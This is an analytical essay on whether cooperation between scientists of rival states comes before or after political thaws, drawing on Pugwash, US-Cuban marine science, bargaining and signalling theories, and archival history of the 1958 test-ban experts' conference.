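# Can scientists in rival states build safety cooperation before political relations improve?

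## What scientist channels are and how to tell whether they lead or follow

Scientists from hostile states have met to discuss common dangers since the 1950s, when physicists from both sides of the Cold War began to talk about nuclear weapons and fallout from testing. Later meetings covered missile defence, detecting underground explosions, securing weapons material and, in recent years, advanced AI. Supporters say scientists can start practical cooperation on safety while their governments are still at odds, and that this makes it easier for the governments to reconcile. Sceptics say the scientists meet because relations have already begun to improve, and that their meetings contribute little to the improvement.

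It is hard to tell whether scientist channels lead or follow political relations, because scientists rarely meet across a hostile border without permission. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) describes how governments on several sides controlled participation in the Pugwash conferences, a series of private East-West meetings on nuclear weapons that began in 1957. Soviet authorities decided which East European scientists could go and whether the topics were suitable. The Chinese Communist Party picked delegates for political reliability, briefed them before they left and debriefed them afterwards. In the early 1960s the US State Department barred advisers to the US arms control agency from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. So when a channel opens, the governments have usually allowed it, and their permission may be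 the first sign of a change in policy. In that case, contact would come before reconciliation even if the scientists had no influence.

### The terms

A scientist channel is repeated contact between scientists of rival states on a safety or security question, either private or with official permission. Examples include Pugwash and the lab-to-lab programmes of the 1990s, in which American nuclear weapons laboratories worked directly with Russian and Chinese ones. The lab-to-lab programmes count even though governments owned the laboratories. Safety cooperation is joint or coordinated work to prevent accidents, misuse or unintended conflict. It does not include other joint research, such as a neutrino paper by two physicists from rival states. A thaw, called détente during the Cold War, is a visible improvement in political relations between rivals, such as a summit, an agreement or the easing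 of a hostile measure.

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I means talks between officials, Track 1.5 means unofficial talks that officials also attend, and Track II means talks among private persons only. Many of the cases predate these terms. Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer, first used "Track Two" in 1981, according to Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015). Usage is still loose. *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, a page by NCAFP, an American organisation that convenes such meetings, groups officials, former officials and policy specialists together under both labels.

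People also move between tracks. The historian John Krige, writing in the forum of Evangelista and colleagues, cites Hans Thirring, who represented Austria at the International Atomic Energy Agency one day and attended a Pugwash meeting in his "personal" capacity the next. Krige thinks it made no difference whether Jerome Wiesner, the American president's science adviser, came to Pugwash privately or officially, since he would have presented the views then current in Washington either way. A channel's official or unofficial label therefore shows who took part but little about whose ideas they brought.

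### Before a treaty, before a thaw

A fair test of whether a scientist channel led or followed a political thaw compares the channel's start with the first visible act of the thaw. Advocates often compare it with a treaty instead, which favors the channel because a treaty comes near the end of a political process. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev held their first summit in November 1985 and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of ground-launched missiles, in December 1987. A joint project that began in the summer of 1986 would come more than a year before the treaty but after the summit.

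Relations between two states also warm and cool repeatedly. Scientists may conceive a channel during one thaw, keep it going through the next freeze and see it produce results in the following thaw, so the channel follows one thaw and precedes another. Anyone claiming that a channel led or followed a thaw therefore has to say which thaw they mean. These are the turning points that matter for the American-Soviet and American-Russian cases.

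| Date | Event | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| July 1955 | American, Soviet, British and French leaders meet in Geneva, the first such summit since 1945 | Warmer |
| November 1956 | Soviet troops crush the Hungarian uprising | Colder |
| May 1960 | Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 spy plane; the Paris summit collapses | Colder |
| October 1962 | The Cuban missile crisis brings the two states close to nuclear war | Colder |
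| June to August 1963 | The two governments agree on a hotline, then sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty with Britain | Warmer |
| August 1968 | Soviet-led forces invade Czechoslovakia | Colder |
| November 1969 | Strategic arms talks open in Helsinki | Warmer |
| May 1972 | Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow | Warmer |
| December 1979 | Soviet troops enter Afghanistan | Colder |
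| November 1983 | Soviet negotiators walk out of missile talks as new American missiles reach Europe | Colder |
| November 1985 | Reagan and Gorbachev hold their first summit, in Geneva | Warmer |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty | Warmer |
| December 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves | Warmer |
| March 2014 | Russia annexes Crimea | Colder |
| February 2022 | Russia begins its full-scale invasion of Ukraine | Colder |

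American-Chinese relations have also warmed and cooled, and trade has mattered more in them. The latest warming came through trade talks. In September 2026 the two governments held their first AI dialogue within such talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

| Date | Event | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| January 1979 | Washington and Beijing establish full diplomatic relations | Warmer |
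| June 1989 | Chinese troops kill protesters in Beijing; Washington imposes sanctions | Colder |
| March 1996 | China fires missiles into waters near Taiwan; the US sends two carrier groups | Colder |
| October 1997 | Jiang Zemin makes a state visit to Washington | Warmer |
| May 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade; a congressional report accuses China of stealing nuclear weapons designs | Colder |
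| 2018 | The two states begin a tariff war | Colder |
| October 2022 | Washington restricts exports of advanced chips to China | Colder |
| November 2023 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping meet in California and agree to government talks on AI | Warmer |
| April 2025 | Each side raises tariffs on the other above 100 per cent | Colder |
| October 2025 | Donald Trump and Xi agree on a trade truce in South Korea | Warmer |
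| September 2026 | The two governments discuss AI within their trade talks | Warmer |

### Three tests

Process tracing is political scientists' term for the close examination of cause and effect within a single case. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* divides this work into establishing that the first event happened, that the later outcome happened, and that the first caused the second. For scientist channels, nearly all the difficulty is in establishing causation, and three tests help with that.

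The order test is whether the cooperation began before the thaw, not just before a treaty. Dated letters, minutes, contracts and travel records can usually be obtained and set on a timeline beside government actions. TASO's *Process tracing*, a guide for evaluators, recommends such a timeline partly because it establishes what came first. A channel passes if the scientists were already doing joint safety work when the first sign of thaw appeared. It fails if they started later, or if they had only exchanged courtesies until their leaders met. Methodologists call this a hoop test, which a hypothesis must pass to survive (*Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, 2014). Passing only weakly supports the hypothesis, since many things precede a thaw without causing it.

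A channel passes the transmission test if someone can trace an idea, a measurement or a relationship from the scientists to a government decision. A good trace might be a scientist's memorandum in a minister's file whose figures turn up in the negotiating position, or an official who met a counterpart through the channel and later bargained with them. A channel fails if the only evidence is a resemblance between what scientists recommended and what governments did. This is close to a "smoking gun" test. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, passing such a test strongly supports an explanation, while failing weakens it but does not eliminate it. Here, a channel may fail because the trace is in records that researchers can't see. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, point out that many of the relevant records are still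 classified.

They also borrow a distinction between direct influence on state policy and indirect influence on the climate of opinion in which officials make policy. They judge that Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence too. A search for traces will mostly find direct influence, so it probably undercounts what scientists achieve. It can also overcount, because ideas pass from governments to scientists as well as from scientists to governments. Governments tend to send people they trust, and such people have access to officials with or without a conference. If a scientist carries a government's proposal to the other side and the other side accepts it, the channel can be valuable for delivering the proposal, but the idea came from the government.

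The counterfactual test is whether the decision would probably have been different, or later, without the channel. No archive holds the answer directly, so any verdict is a matter of probability. Researchers can check whether the same idea was reaching the leader from intelligence agencies or official negotiators, whether the leader had already decided, and whether talks had stalled on a point that the scientists then settled. They can also compare the case with similar rivals who had no channel, where there are any. A channel passes if the other routes to the decision look blocked or slow, and fails if the leader would have made the same decision just as soon without it.

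Cooperation between American and Cuban marine scientists shows how the tests work in a case outside the nuclear field. *The Effectiveness of Science Diplomacy between Adversarial States* (Rüland, 2023) reconstructs this cooperation, which two American environmental organisations began around 2000. When the Deepwater Horizon oil spill threatened Cuban waters in 2010, the US Coast Guard could reach its Cuban counterpart only through the two foreign ministries. Cuban officials turned for information to one of the organisations, the Environmental Defense Fund, which raised the problem with the State Department and the newspapers. In 2011 the US government let a senior official of its ocean agency attend a workshop in Cuba. In December 2014 the two presidents announced that they would restore relations. The same official then led the agency's approaches to the Cuban government, and in November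 2015 the countries signed their first environmental accord in decades.

The marine work passes the test of order by about fourteen years if the thaw began in December 2014. But Barack Obama had talked of easing relations since 2008. The fisheries research began before that too, but the diplomacy that grew out of it, including every episode with political weight, came later. The evidence for transmission looks solid because one can trace a particular official from the workshop to the negotiations, though much of it comes from interviews with two managers of the project.

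The case is weaker evidence that a scientist channel can improve relations by itself. Rüland concludes that the organisations alone would probably not have done so if the heads of state had not been receptive. Still, I see no reason in the record to doubt that the 2015 accord would have taken longer without people who already knew one another. Sea turtles and fish stocks are also easier subjects for two hostile governments than nuclear warheads.

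### Four possible findings

A channel leads when it passes all three tests: order, transmission and counterfactual. It follows when the cooperation starts after political relations improve, or has to wait for them to improve. A channel that follows can still be useful. Scientists who arrive after the first summit may supply the measurement that lets negotiators finish, in which case the channel passes the transmission and counterfactual tests but fails the order test. A channel runs alongside when scientists meet for years, and perhaps do good work and become friends, without affecting any decision.

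A channel can also do harm by giving a government cover, spreading dangerous knowledge or falsely reassuring the other side. Gordon Barrett, one of the historians whose work Evangelista and colleagues discuss, argues that China took part in Pugwash partly to obscure its nuclear ambitions, and withdrew after its first bomb test in 1964 made this impossible. Krige replies that other delegations served national strategies too, and that Barrett assumes without evidence that the other participants were fooled. Krige's objection sets the right standard. A claim of harm needs evidence that the false reassurance affected somebody's decision, not just that a government intended to deceive, and a claim of success likewise needs evidence that the channel affected a decision.

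### Who writes the record, and which cases become famous

Much of what is known about these channels comes from people who ran them. Lodovica Clavarino, another reviewer in the same forum, notes that many works on Pugwash are by Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders. Pugwash's leaders also wrote an official history that treated their first patron, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, as only a source of money and logistics, according to *Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961* (2023). Turchetti, Adamson and colleagues (2020), in *Just Needham to Nixon?*, find the same pattern in the wider literature on "science diplomacy", the use of scientific cooperation to improve relations between states. Two of the first people to write its history, Norman Neureiter and Vaughan Turekian, both served as science adviser at the State Department and had an interest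 in promoting science diplomacy.

Participants' testimony can mislead even when it is honest. The scientists and project managers whom Rüland interviewed mostly counted a collaboration as successful if it built lasting trust among the researchers, whereas a science-diplomacy official in the same interviews wanted it to contribute to a diplomatic goal. When a veteran of a channel recalls that "it worked", they may mean that it built trust among researchers, but a reader interested in politics will think they mean that it served a diplomatic goal. Testimony is stronger evidence when an official with no stake in the channel or a document from the time confirms it.

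Rüland's study also cannot show how often scientist channels succeed, because of how she chose her case. She searched for collaborations between rivals that had lasted through bad times and helped the two governments communicate, found only a few, and studied one. That is a reasonable way to learn what success requires, and she warns against generalising from it. But if forty pairs of rivals have a scientist channel and ten of them reconcile, while ten of forty pairs without a channel also reconcile, the channels make no difference. A historian who studied only the ten reconciliations with a channel would find that scientists had met before every one, and could wrongly conclude that the meetings helped.

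Choosing cases by their outcome has changed results in published work on other subjects. Geddes's *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* tested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed in all three.

The evidence can also understate the scientists' influence. Confidential meetings may have had effects that nobody wrote down, and there are no records of a crisis that never happened. Kraft and colleagues give the informality of Pugwash as one reason its achievements are so difficult to assess. A lack of evidence for influence should count for less where the archives are closed than where historians have searched them.

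## Theories of why scientific contact should change politics, or should not

Political leaders often have to decide about dangers they do not understand. A minister considering a ban on nuclear tests, for example, has to ask experts whether instruments can tell an explosion from an earthquake. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a special journal issue, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) built a theory on this dependence. He calls a group with recognised expertise in a field an epistemic community if its members share four things: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Two seismologists who read a signal the same way but disagree about whether testing should stop would not belong to the same community.

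Experts often gain influence after a crisis or an unexpected finding, when leaders see that their usual rules of thumb no longer work and ask experts to explain what causes what. Their explanation can change what the leaders think their country's interests are. Some of the experts then take posts in ministries and international bodies, so their views outlast the crisis. If experts on both sides of a rivalry belong to the same community, the two governments get similar advice, and their policies may converge without either giving way.

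Nuclear strategy suits this theory well, because no two nuclear powers had fought a war and leaders had little except theory to go on. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that a community of American experts supplied the theories and models, and so played a key role in creating the idea of nuclear arms control that other countries later took up. Adler describes this community as several factions united against common opponents, and thinks political selection decided which of the new ideas survived. If so, the experts influenced policy by supplying the options politicians chose from.

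Haas acknowledges that where experts disagree, politics tends to settle the question, and that earlier research on science advisers in the United States had found their influence slight and short-lived. Some of his contributors assume that leaders defer only to advice that serves goals they already have. Another contributor, John Ikenberry, studied the economists who planned the Anglo-American postwar settlement and found that expert agreement was possible only on matters far from political controversy. Nuclear weapons are seldom far from it. The next two decades of research did not settle how often expert communities succeed, since, according to Cross (2013) in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, most of it looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases.

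### Starting with practical work

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar working in Britain, made an older and more ambitious argument, known as functionalism, in the 1940s. He wanted states to begin with practical needs they shared, such as transport or disease control, and to assign each one to an international technical agency. He expected that as the agencies multiplied and people came to depend on them, governments would have more to lose from conflict, and cooperation would gradually produce peace. By this reasoning, scientists from rival states should choose a politically uncontroversial subject and keep working on it together.

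Haas thinks these hopes were not met. He cites studies from the 1970s which found that governments guarded their autonomy in technical fields as closely as in security. They became less willing to coordinate once they noticed the political drawbacks, and many foreign ministries resisted technical ministries that moved into their areas of responsibility.

Those findings weigh more against Mitrany's full programme than against joint safety work. Two states that exchange accident reports give up no authority, so their foreign ministries have less to resist. The contacts between American and Cuban marine scientists, which later proved useful to diplomats, fit this modest version of functionalism fairly well. But functionalism can explain a political reconciliation only if cooperation spreads from easy subjects to hard ones, and that remains doubtful.

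### Reaching the people who decide

Expert agreement can change policy only if people in power hear of it. In *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*, a collection that includes his 1994 article on the end of the Cold War, Risse asks why the same Western ideas about security had different effects in Moscow, Bonn and Washington. He argues that people promoting an idea across borders must first gain access to the target country's political system, then find allies there who can form a winning coalition. Political institutions determine how difficult each step is.

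The Soviet Union had few channels for influencing policy because a small leadership decided whom to listen to. But anyone who persuaded that leadership did not also have to persuade a parliament or the public. In the United States, almost anyone could find a sympathetic member of Congress, but coalitions shifted constantly and lasting influence was rare. West Germany fell between the two, with strong parties that adopted ideas slowly but then kept them.

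Risse's main example is "common security", the idea that in the nuclear age neither side can be safe unless its opponent also feels safe. German Social Democrats and peace researchers developed it, and the Palme Commission, an international group of mostly senior politicians, published it in 1982. Georgii Arbatov, who ran the Soviet institute for US and Canadian studies, sat on the commission and later advised Gorbachev. In February 1986 Gorbachev used very similar language in a report to the Communist Party congress. By Risse's count, the idea took less than four years to affect Soviet policy and about ten to win over West Germany, while in Washington it remained a minority view.

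The commission met during the freeze that followed the invasion of Afghanistan, but Gorbachev gave his report three months after his first summit with Reagan. Risse found almost no effect on Soviet foreign policy before Gorbachev took power. On this account, scientists and other outsiders can develop ideas and contacts while relations are poor, but these go unused until a leader wants them.

There is also a fair case that contact with the West passed ideas to Soviet policymakers. Gorbachev said his views were close or identical to those of the Palme Commission and the European Social Democrats. Ideas could also travel through scholars. Andrei Kokoshin, Arbatov's deputy, regularly attended a Pugwash working group on conventional forces, set up in 1984, and became a leading Soviet advocate of armies built only for defence. Risse concedes that Gorbachev may have cited Western thinkers to make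 his own policy look respectable, and that persuasion cannot be separated from justification in this case.

Risse points out that economic decline gave Soviet leaders a reason to change course but did not determine which course they took. They could have returned to the arms control of the 1970s, or reformed the economy and kept the repressive state, as China's leaders did. It is therefore plausible that outside ideas shaped the content of the new policy, though this is weaker evidence that those ideas caused the change.

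The comparison of speeds is also less reliable than it looks, because Risse measures the two cases differently. He counts the Soviet case from the publication of a report until the leadership changed its policy, and the German case from when researchers began to promote the idea until there was a national consensus. In any case, a single change of leader accounts for the fast Soviet result, since the same centralised system had produced almost nothing under Brezhnev.

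Comparing one country at different times gives better support for Risse's theory. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) finds that a transnational community of disarmament advocates had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy in the 1980s, including on nuclear testing and missile defence. As the political system opened up after 1989, such groups were freer to promote their policies but less able to get them implemented. Much else was changing in those years, but this result is what the theory implies. Evangelista's later book, *Unarmed Forces*, gives a reason why outsiders could matter so much in a closed society: Western scientists and activists brought in information and ideas that the system did not otherwise supply. Evangelista concludes that they at times played a crucial part in encouraging moderate responses over hard-line ones.

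### Why rivals refuse deals that help them both

Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, gave sceptics their best-known argument in the late 1980s. A state considering cooperation, he said, asks whether it will gain and also whether its partner will gain more, since today's partner may use the difference in tomorrow's war. He expressed this in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k is how much the state minds a gap in the partner's favour. Suppose a joint project is worth 3 to a state and 5 to its partner. If the state's k is 0.5, it values the project at 2 and accepts. If its k is 2, it values the project at −1 and refuses, although it would gain in absolute terms. Grieco expected k to be higher between old adversaries and on military subjects. If he is right, cooperation has to wait until relations improve and k falls.

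Under this formula, the argument does not apply when both sides gain equally, because the gap is zero and k no longer matters. It is also weak when the shared gain is very large and the gap is small. If preventing an accidental nuclear war is worth 10 to one state and 11 to its rival, the first will refuse only if k exceeds 10. Safety work is therefore one of the more likely subjects for early cooperation. But it can still give one side a military advantage, because visitors who check a safety system may learn how the weapon works.

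Another reply is that k, the worry about relative gains, comes partly from mistrust. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, note that if states knew each other's intentions perfectly, only those with incompatible goals would compete over relative gains. Anything that reduces mistrust would therefore reduce the worry.

### Gray's paradox

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, went further than Grieco, arguing in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control has never worked and never can, because the more two states are inclined to fight, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. In *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, Bauer describes the paradox that arms control is "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible". If this is true, governments will adopt scientists' methods for verifying a treaty only after the danger has passed.

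People still make this argument about today's rivals. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) contends that Russia and China want to displace the United States as the leading power and have no interest in "stability" as Washington understands it. He sees weapons as a symptom of those aims, so negotiating about weapons does not address the cause. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which also published Trachtenberg's paper, argues that arms control does harm as well. It says Washington hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The organisers of talks between scientists could similarly avoid any subject that might end the talks.

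Whether Gray is right depends on what causes wars. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) quotes Robert Jervis, who argued that if arms control aims to make war less likely, a theory of it has to rest on a theory of the causes of war. Technical agreements will not help much where one state wants what another has and is ready to fight for it. But wars can also start from fear, a false alarm or a misread exercise, and two states with opposed ambitions may both want to prevent that. Trachtenberg's evidence about Russian and Chinese ambitions and military build-ups bears on whether Russia and China would accept limits on their forces, but much less on whether they want to avoid an accident.

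Trachtenberg quotes two former American negotiators who disagree with him. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START talks, called in 2025 for parallel negotiations with Moscow and Beijing. William Courtney credits decades of arms control with reducing the risk of nuclear conflict. Bauer replies that arms control now includes exchanging information, building confidence and verifying what others do. Scientists contribute more to this work than to limiting missile numbers, and it requires less of a hostile government.

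Both camps cite the end of the Cold War as evidence. In *Arms Control*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that Western weapons programmes did more than any agreement to end the arms race, because they frustrated the Soviet drive for superiority, and that the Cold War had to be won first. Risse answers that Moscow at first responded to the American build-up by leaving the talks in 1983 and deploying weapons faster, and that some Soviet reformers said the build-up had made their task harder. That timing is evidence against the idea that pressure alone produced the new Soviet policy. But the pressure may still have mattered, since Risse also reports that some reformers saw the Western reaction to Brezhnev as one more reason to change.

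Gray's argument is easy to protect from evidence because, whenever two rivals sign an agreement, a defender can say that relations must already have been good enough. The claim can be tested only by measuring whether relations had improved without relying on the agreement as evidence.

### Trust and costly signals

Two states may arm against each other even though neither intends to attack, because neither can be sure of the other's intentions. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asks how such states could find out that they have nothing to fear. Friendly words don't help, since a hostile state would say the same. A gesture is informative only if it carries a risk that a trustworthy state is more willing to take than an untrustworthy one.

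In a simple example with illustrative numbers, a government must choose whether to cooperate with a rival, and its payoffs depend on what the rival does.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Government cooperates | 4 | −2 |
| Government defects | 3 | 1 |

The government is trustworthy in Kydd's sense because it would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it. An untrustworthy rival always defects, and the example assumes that a trustworthy one cooperates. Let p be the probability that the rival is trustworthy. On average, cooperating is worth 4p − 2(1 − p), or 6p − 2, and defecting is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 2p + 1. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting only if 6p − 2 ≥ 2p + 1, or p ≥ 0.75.

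Suppose p, the chance that the rival is trustworthy, starts at 0.6, so the government defects. The rival then sends its scientists to a conference, as 95 per cent of trustworthy rivals and 85 per cent of untrustworthy ones would. Out of 100 possible rivals, 57 of the 60 trustworthy ones and 34 of the 40 untrustworthy ones attend. The chance that a rival who attends is trustworthy is therefore 57 out of 91, or about 0.63, so the government has learned very little and still defects.

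Admitting foreign instruments to a secret site is stronger evidence that a rival is trustworthy. If 60 of 100 possible rivals are trustworthy, and 90 per cent of those would admit the instruments but only 30 per cent of the others would, then 54 trustworthy rivals and 12 others admit them. The probability that a rival who admits them is trustworthy is therefore 54 out of 66, or about 0.82, up from 0.6, which is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The Soviet decision in 1986 to let American scientists put seismic stations near its test site may have been such a signal.

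| Gesture | p after the rival agrees | p after the rival refuses | Lowest starting p that agreement lifts to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending a conference | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Admitting instruments | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

With these figures, a conference can change the decision only of a government that was almost convinced already. A refusal to attend is stronger evidence than attendance, because nearly every rival attends. Attendance at seven conferences in a row would raise p above 0.75 if each were independent evidence, but a hostile state that finds one conference useful will probably attend the next six too. Even instruments do not persuade a government that starts with p below 0.5.

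Offensive realists, who criticize the signalling argument, doubt that a gesture can be safe enough for a nervous, peaceful state to make yet too dangerous for a hostile state to fake. Kydd answers that states can begin with lower stakes. According to Yoder and Haynes, he holds that trustworthy states can always find a suitable opening move, however deep their initial mistrust, and then proceed to larger matters.

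Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums in a laboratory. The computer made each player either "benign" or "hostile" by setting their payoffs, and told them only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. Each pair played two rounds. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth to twice those in the second.

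As Kydd expected, a cooperative move became better evidence that a player was benign as it became riskier. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves at the lowest opening stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players' trust rose accordingly. Pairs of benign players cooperated in the final round most often when the opening stakes were in the middle of the range.

However, players' initial trust affected cooperation more than the model predicted. When players knew that only one partner in three was benign, benign pairs failed to cooperate in the final round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes where cooperation was possible under the model. Students playing for a dollar differ greatly from heads of government, who have advisers and far more to lose. But the experiment reproduced the model's assumptions almost exactly, which made it an easy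 test for the model. The shortfall in cooperation is therefore a reason to expect that deeply hostile states will need more than one well-chosen gesture.

Scientists can devise, propose and carry out a measurement, but only a government can open a secret site, and doing so eases a hostile measure. Opening a site may therefore be both the hardest signal for a government to send through a scientific channel and the first visible act of a thaw. In that case, researchers testing whether cooperation came before better relations have to look at the joint work or proposal that led to the opening.

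### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Order | Subject matter | Contact that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Experts agree first; governments act when a shock makes them unsure | Technical questions on which experts agree | Networks whose members advise their governments |
| Functionalism | Work begins before the thaw and helps to bring it about | Practical needs with little political weight | Long-running joint work |
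| Transnational access | Contact comes before the thaw; its effect waits for a receptive leader | Ideas that fit what the leader already wants | In centralised states, ties to the leader's advisers; elsewhere, broad alliances |
| Relative gains | Cooperation follows the thaw unless gains are nearly equal | Dangers whose removal gives neither side an advantage | Balanced exchanges that reveal few secrets |
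| Gray's paradox | Arms control follows the thaw | Matters of little military importance | None, until political aims change |
| Costly signals | A revealing gesture comes before wider cooperation | Things a hostile state would want to hide | Access that a hostile government would refuse |

Several of these predictions conflict, and historical cases can be most informative on those points. Functionalists would start with uncontroversial subjects, but in Kydd's model cooperation on such subjects reveals almost nothing about intentions. Grieco's argument implies that governments will resist the disclosures that would most reassure their rivals. Haas and Risse disagree about what causes policy to change. A case in which the same experts gave the same advice for years and policy moved only when a new leader arrived would support Risse, while one in which a sitting leader changed course after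 a technical surprise would support Haas. The strongest evidence against Gray's claim would be a serious limit on weapons that two governments accepted while both were still taking new hostile measures against each other.

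## Archival histories of the nuclear test ban, 1957 to 1963

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. It was the first major arms control agreement of the Cold War. People who favor talks between scientists in rival states often count the treaty as a success for such talks, because scientists from both sides had by then spent six years discussing nuclear weapons and how to monitor a ban. Some met privately at the Pugwash conferences, and others met in Geneva on their governments' behalf.

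Much of the detail comes from *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), which is based on the negotiating records and interviews with Eisenhower, three presidential science advisers and most of the American scientists involved. Jacobson and Stein wrote while many files were still closed, and they mention no Soviet interviewees, so their evidence is much better for the US government's motives than for the Soviet government's.

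### How Pugwash began

The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat met in April 1954 during a BBC television programme about the hydrogen bomb, as Rotblat recalls in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* (1998). Some weeks earlier the United States had exploded a bomb equal to 15 million tons of TNT at Bikini, a Pacific atoll. In July 1955 Russell published a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein and others, that called for an end to the arms race and asked scientists to meet and discuss the danger. In *The early days of Pugwash*, a memoir in Physics Today, a founder credits Russell with starting the Pugwash movement.

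Russell's group planned to meet in India, but the Suez crisis of 1956 forced them to cancel. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton then paid for them to come to his house in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. According to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), twenty-two scientists met there in July 1957, four of them from the Soviet Union. A twenty-third, the left-leaning physicist Eric Burhop, took part, but the organisers left him off the official list to make the meeting look more politically moderate.

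They soon wanted to be rid of Eaton for the same reason. He compared the FBI to the Gestapo on American television in 1958 and won the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. The Ford Foundation refused to fund Pugwash, partly because of his politics. In 1960 the American organisers wrote to the newspapers that he had no part in running the conferences. Soviet members of the organising committee had argued for treating him more gently, since the Soviet government thought highly of him.

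The break made it easier for people close to the American government to attend, but it cost money. Karnofsky (2019) reports in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* that the American group wanted $50,000 for 1963 and in most years had to manage on about half that.

Only people invited by the organising committee could attend Pugwash conferences, and invitations often followed a member's personal recommendation. Kraft and Sachse found that senior British and American members tried to include Western scientists from both the political left and right, preferably some with government ties. In the Soviet Union, the Academy of Sciences nominated participants and the Communist Party leadership approved them. Alexander Topchiev, a chemist on the organising committee, was also a senior official of the Academy. Western participants could therefore assume that Moscow tolerated what a Soviet delegate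 said, but not that it was Soviet policy.

At an official meeting on seismic research in 1960, Soviet scientists took positions that their diplomats then had to retract, even though the scientists were closely supervised. Jacobson and Stein think this embarrassment made Moscow reluctant to send experts to another such meeting.

### The Conference of Experts

The most consequential meeting of scientists in these years was the Conference of Experts, not a Pugwash meeting. In August 1957, a month after the first Pugwash conference, the American government proposed technical talks on monitoring a test ban. The Soviet Union suspended its tests in the spring of 1958, and that July the two sides sent scientists to the conference in Geneva to study how to detect violations of a possible ban. James Fisk, an American physicist, led the Western group, and Evgeny Fedorov, a Soviet geophysicist, led the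 Eastern one. A senior Soviet diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, sat with Fedorov's delegation.

The experts examined four ways of detecting an explosion: sound waves in air and water, radio signals, radioactive debris and seismic waves. They agreed easily about sound and radio. Debris was harder to agree on, because the West wanted aircraft to collect it and the Soviet government did not want foreign aircraft overhead. The experts settled on flights by the host country's aircraft, along fixed routes, with foreign observers aboard.

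Underground explosions gave the experts the most trouble, because only seismic waves reveal them at a distance and earthquakes make seismic waves too. To tell the two apart, the Western scientists relied on "first motion", the direction in which the ground first moves at a distant station. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. Stations have to be close enough to detect that small first movement above the background noise, so the number of stations depended on how small an explosion the system had to detect. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test named Rainier.

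| Proposal | Control posts | Estimated performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Identifies 5 per cent of 1-kiloton explosions, 50 per cent at 5 kilotons and 90 per cent at 20 (a Western estimate) |
| American calculation | About 650 | Identifies 90 per cent of 1-kiloton explosions |
| British, which both sides adopted | 170 to 180, including ships | Recognises as natural 90 per cent of earthquakes that resemble a 5-kiloton explosion, but few that resemble 1 kiloton |

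Choosing among these systems was a political decision about how much cheating a government could tolerate, and the Western scientists had no instructions on it. Fisk tried to find out whether Washington could accept the risks of the British plan but got no assurance. He suggested reporting all three systems with their strengths and weaknesses, but Fedorov would accept only a report that presented a single system. According to Jacobson and Stein, many of the Western scientists had not realised at the start that diplomats would later base negotiations on their figures.

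The report also estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from explosions of about 5 kilotons. In such cases the control organisation could send inspectors to the site. The experts left open how many inspections there should be and who could demand one.

On 22 August 1958, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the experts' report. He also offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did not resume testing. All three nuclear powers stopped that autumn, and none tested again until the Soviet Union did so in September 1961.

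This traces a government decision to scientists about as clearly as one could hope, but it is less clear that the moratorium depended on them. State Department officials wanted to respond to the Soviet suspension and to public pressure over testing, while the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission thought a ban on its own would endanger the country. But American officials had argued for years that disagreement over controls was the main obstacle to disarmament, and that argument was hard to sustain once American and Soviet experts had agreed on them. The conference probably made the moratorium happen sooner.

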